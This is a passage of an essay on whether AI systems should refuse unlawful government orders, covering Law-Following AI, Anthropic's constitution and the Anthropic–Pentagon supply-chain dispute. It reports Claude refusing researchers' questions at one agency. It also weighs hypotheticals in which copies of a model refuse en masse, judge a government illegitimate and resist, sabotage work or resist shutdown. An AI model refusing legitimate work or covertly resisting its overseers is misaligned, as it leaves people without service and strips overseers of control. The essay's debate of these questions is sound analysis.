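If machines replace the people who might refuse, developers could build those machines to refuse too. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) make the legal case for this in *Law-Following AI*. They worry about "AI henchmen", which would serve their masters loyally and break the law whenever that was useful. A human henchman may fear prison or have a conscience, but an AI need not. They propose that developers design AI agents to refuse seriously illegal acts, and that the law impose duties on these agents without granting them rights. They want the government to use only such agents where the stakes are high.

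Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct that the company tries to train into the model. It notes that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to help them, including soldiers and officials, and that AI might remove this check. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to regard itself as one of those helpers and refuse, even if Anthropic itself makes the request, much as Dario Amodei said he hoped human soldiers would refuse.

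A published aim is weak evidence of how a model would behave under a government that wanted something else. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general models, and the company says that some specialised ones don't fully fit it. A government could also divide the work, as in the Paris round-up. It could give one copy of a model the list of addresses, another the bus timetable and a third the wording of the notice. Each copy might correctly judge its own part lawful.

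### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how one government reacted when a supplier set limits on military use. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon had used a version of Claude for national security work since March 2025, under a policy that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

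At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "veto power" over his department. He gave the company three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. Otherwise, he would either declare it a risk to the military supply chain or use emergency powers to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March, under two statutes.

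The two federal courts that considered the designations disagreed.

| Court | Date | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| District court in California | 27 August 2026 | Unlawful; the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it |
| Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | 25 September 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, under the other statute |

According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court accepted as reasonable the Pentagon's fear that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The court did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. The judges' evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's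 *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the problem. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in her dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as reported in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation stands, and the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts.

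The limits were terms in a contract, and Claude itself refused nothing in the negotiations. The district court found that Anthropic could neither enforce those terms through the software nor see how the Pentagon used it. The case is therefore better evidence about companies than about models. Hegseth replaced Anthropic when it refused, much as Beijing's leaders replaced General Xu Qinxian when he refused. Having several suppliers protects a government against one disloyal system, and it also made Anthropic easier to replace.

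The ruling could still affect models that refuse orders. The appeals court held that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* adds that the government might use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A company that trained its model to refuse unlawful orders would have to consider whether the Pentagon might call that a risk too.

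Law-following AI would not have settled the original disagreement, because the Pentagon was asking only for lawful uses. Anthropic objected that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without supervision. An AI that obeyed every law would still carry out surveillance that the law did not yet forbid.

### Is an AI that can refuse its government a danger?

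Whatever his motives, Hegseth's complaint about a veto has a serious argument behind it. Voters can remove a president but not the company employees who decide what a model will refuse. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, said in a court declaration that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic had expected the military to phone for permission whenever it needed an exception to one of the limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California saw no evidence that the company wanted any further say over operations. But a general in the middle of an attack might reasonably object even to having to phone for permission.

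Refusal by software also differs from refusal by soldiers in scale. Human soldiers disagree with one another, so a mistaken refusal usually involves few of them. If a million copies of one model made the same mistake about the law, they would all refuse at once, and an enemy who learned how to cause that mistake could disarm a country. An AI that judged its government illegitimate and acted on that judgement would be attempting something close to a coup. In an AI-run chain of command, a model that decided which orders were lawful would be exercising the power that refusal was supposed to restrain.

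The effect of refusal depends on whether it includes active resistance. A soldier who puts down his rifle is less dangerous than one who turns it on his officers. Anthropic's constitution similarly allows Claude to decline a task openly as a conscientious objector, but does not allow it to lie, sabotage the work or resist being shut down. An AI that followed these rules would leave the government free to find someone else to do the job. Secret shirking by humans has saved many lives, but it would be unacceptable in software because nobody could then distinguish a model that objected on moral grounds from a faulty or disloyal one.

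Software that can refuse orders addresses the fear of a coup better than the fear of a failure in battle, where people may die if a system stops. Limiting refusal to a short list of plain crimes would reduce that risk, but it would also let through the ordinary, lawful-looking orders that an AI-run government would mostly give. A government could reduce the risk further by keeping enough trained people to take over whenever the software refused, but those people could refuse too.
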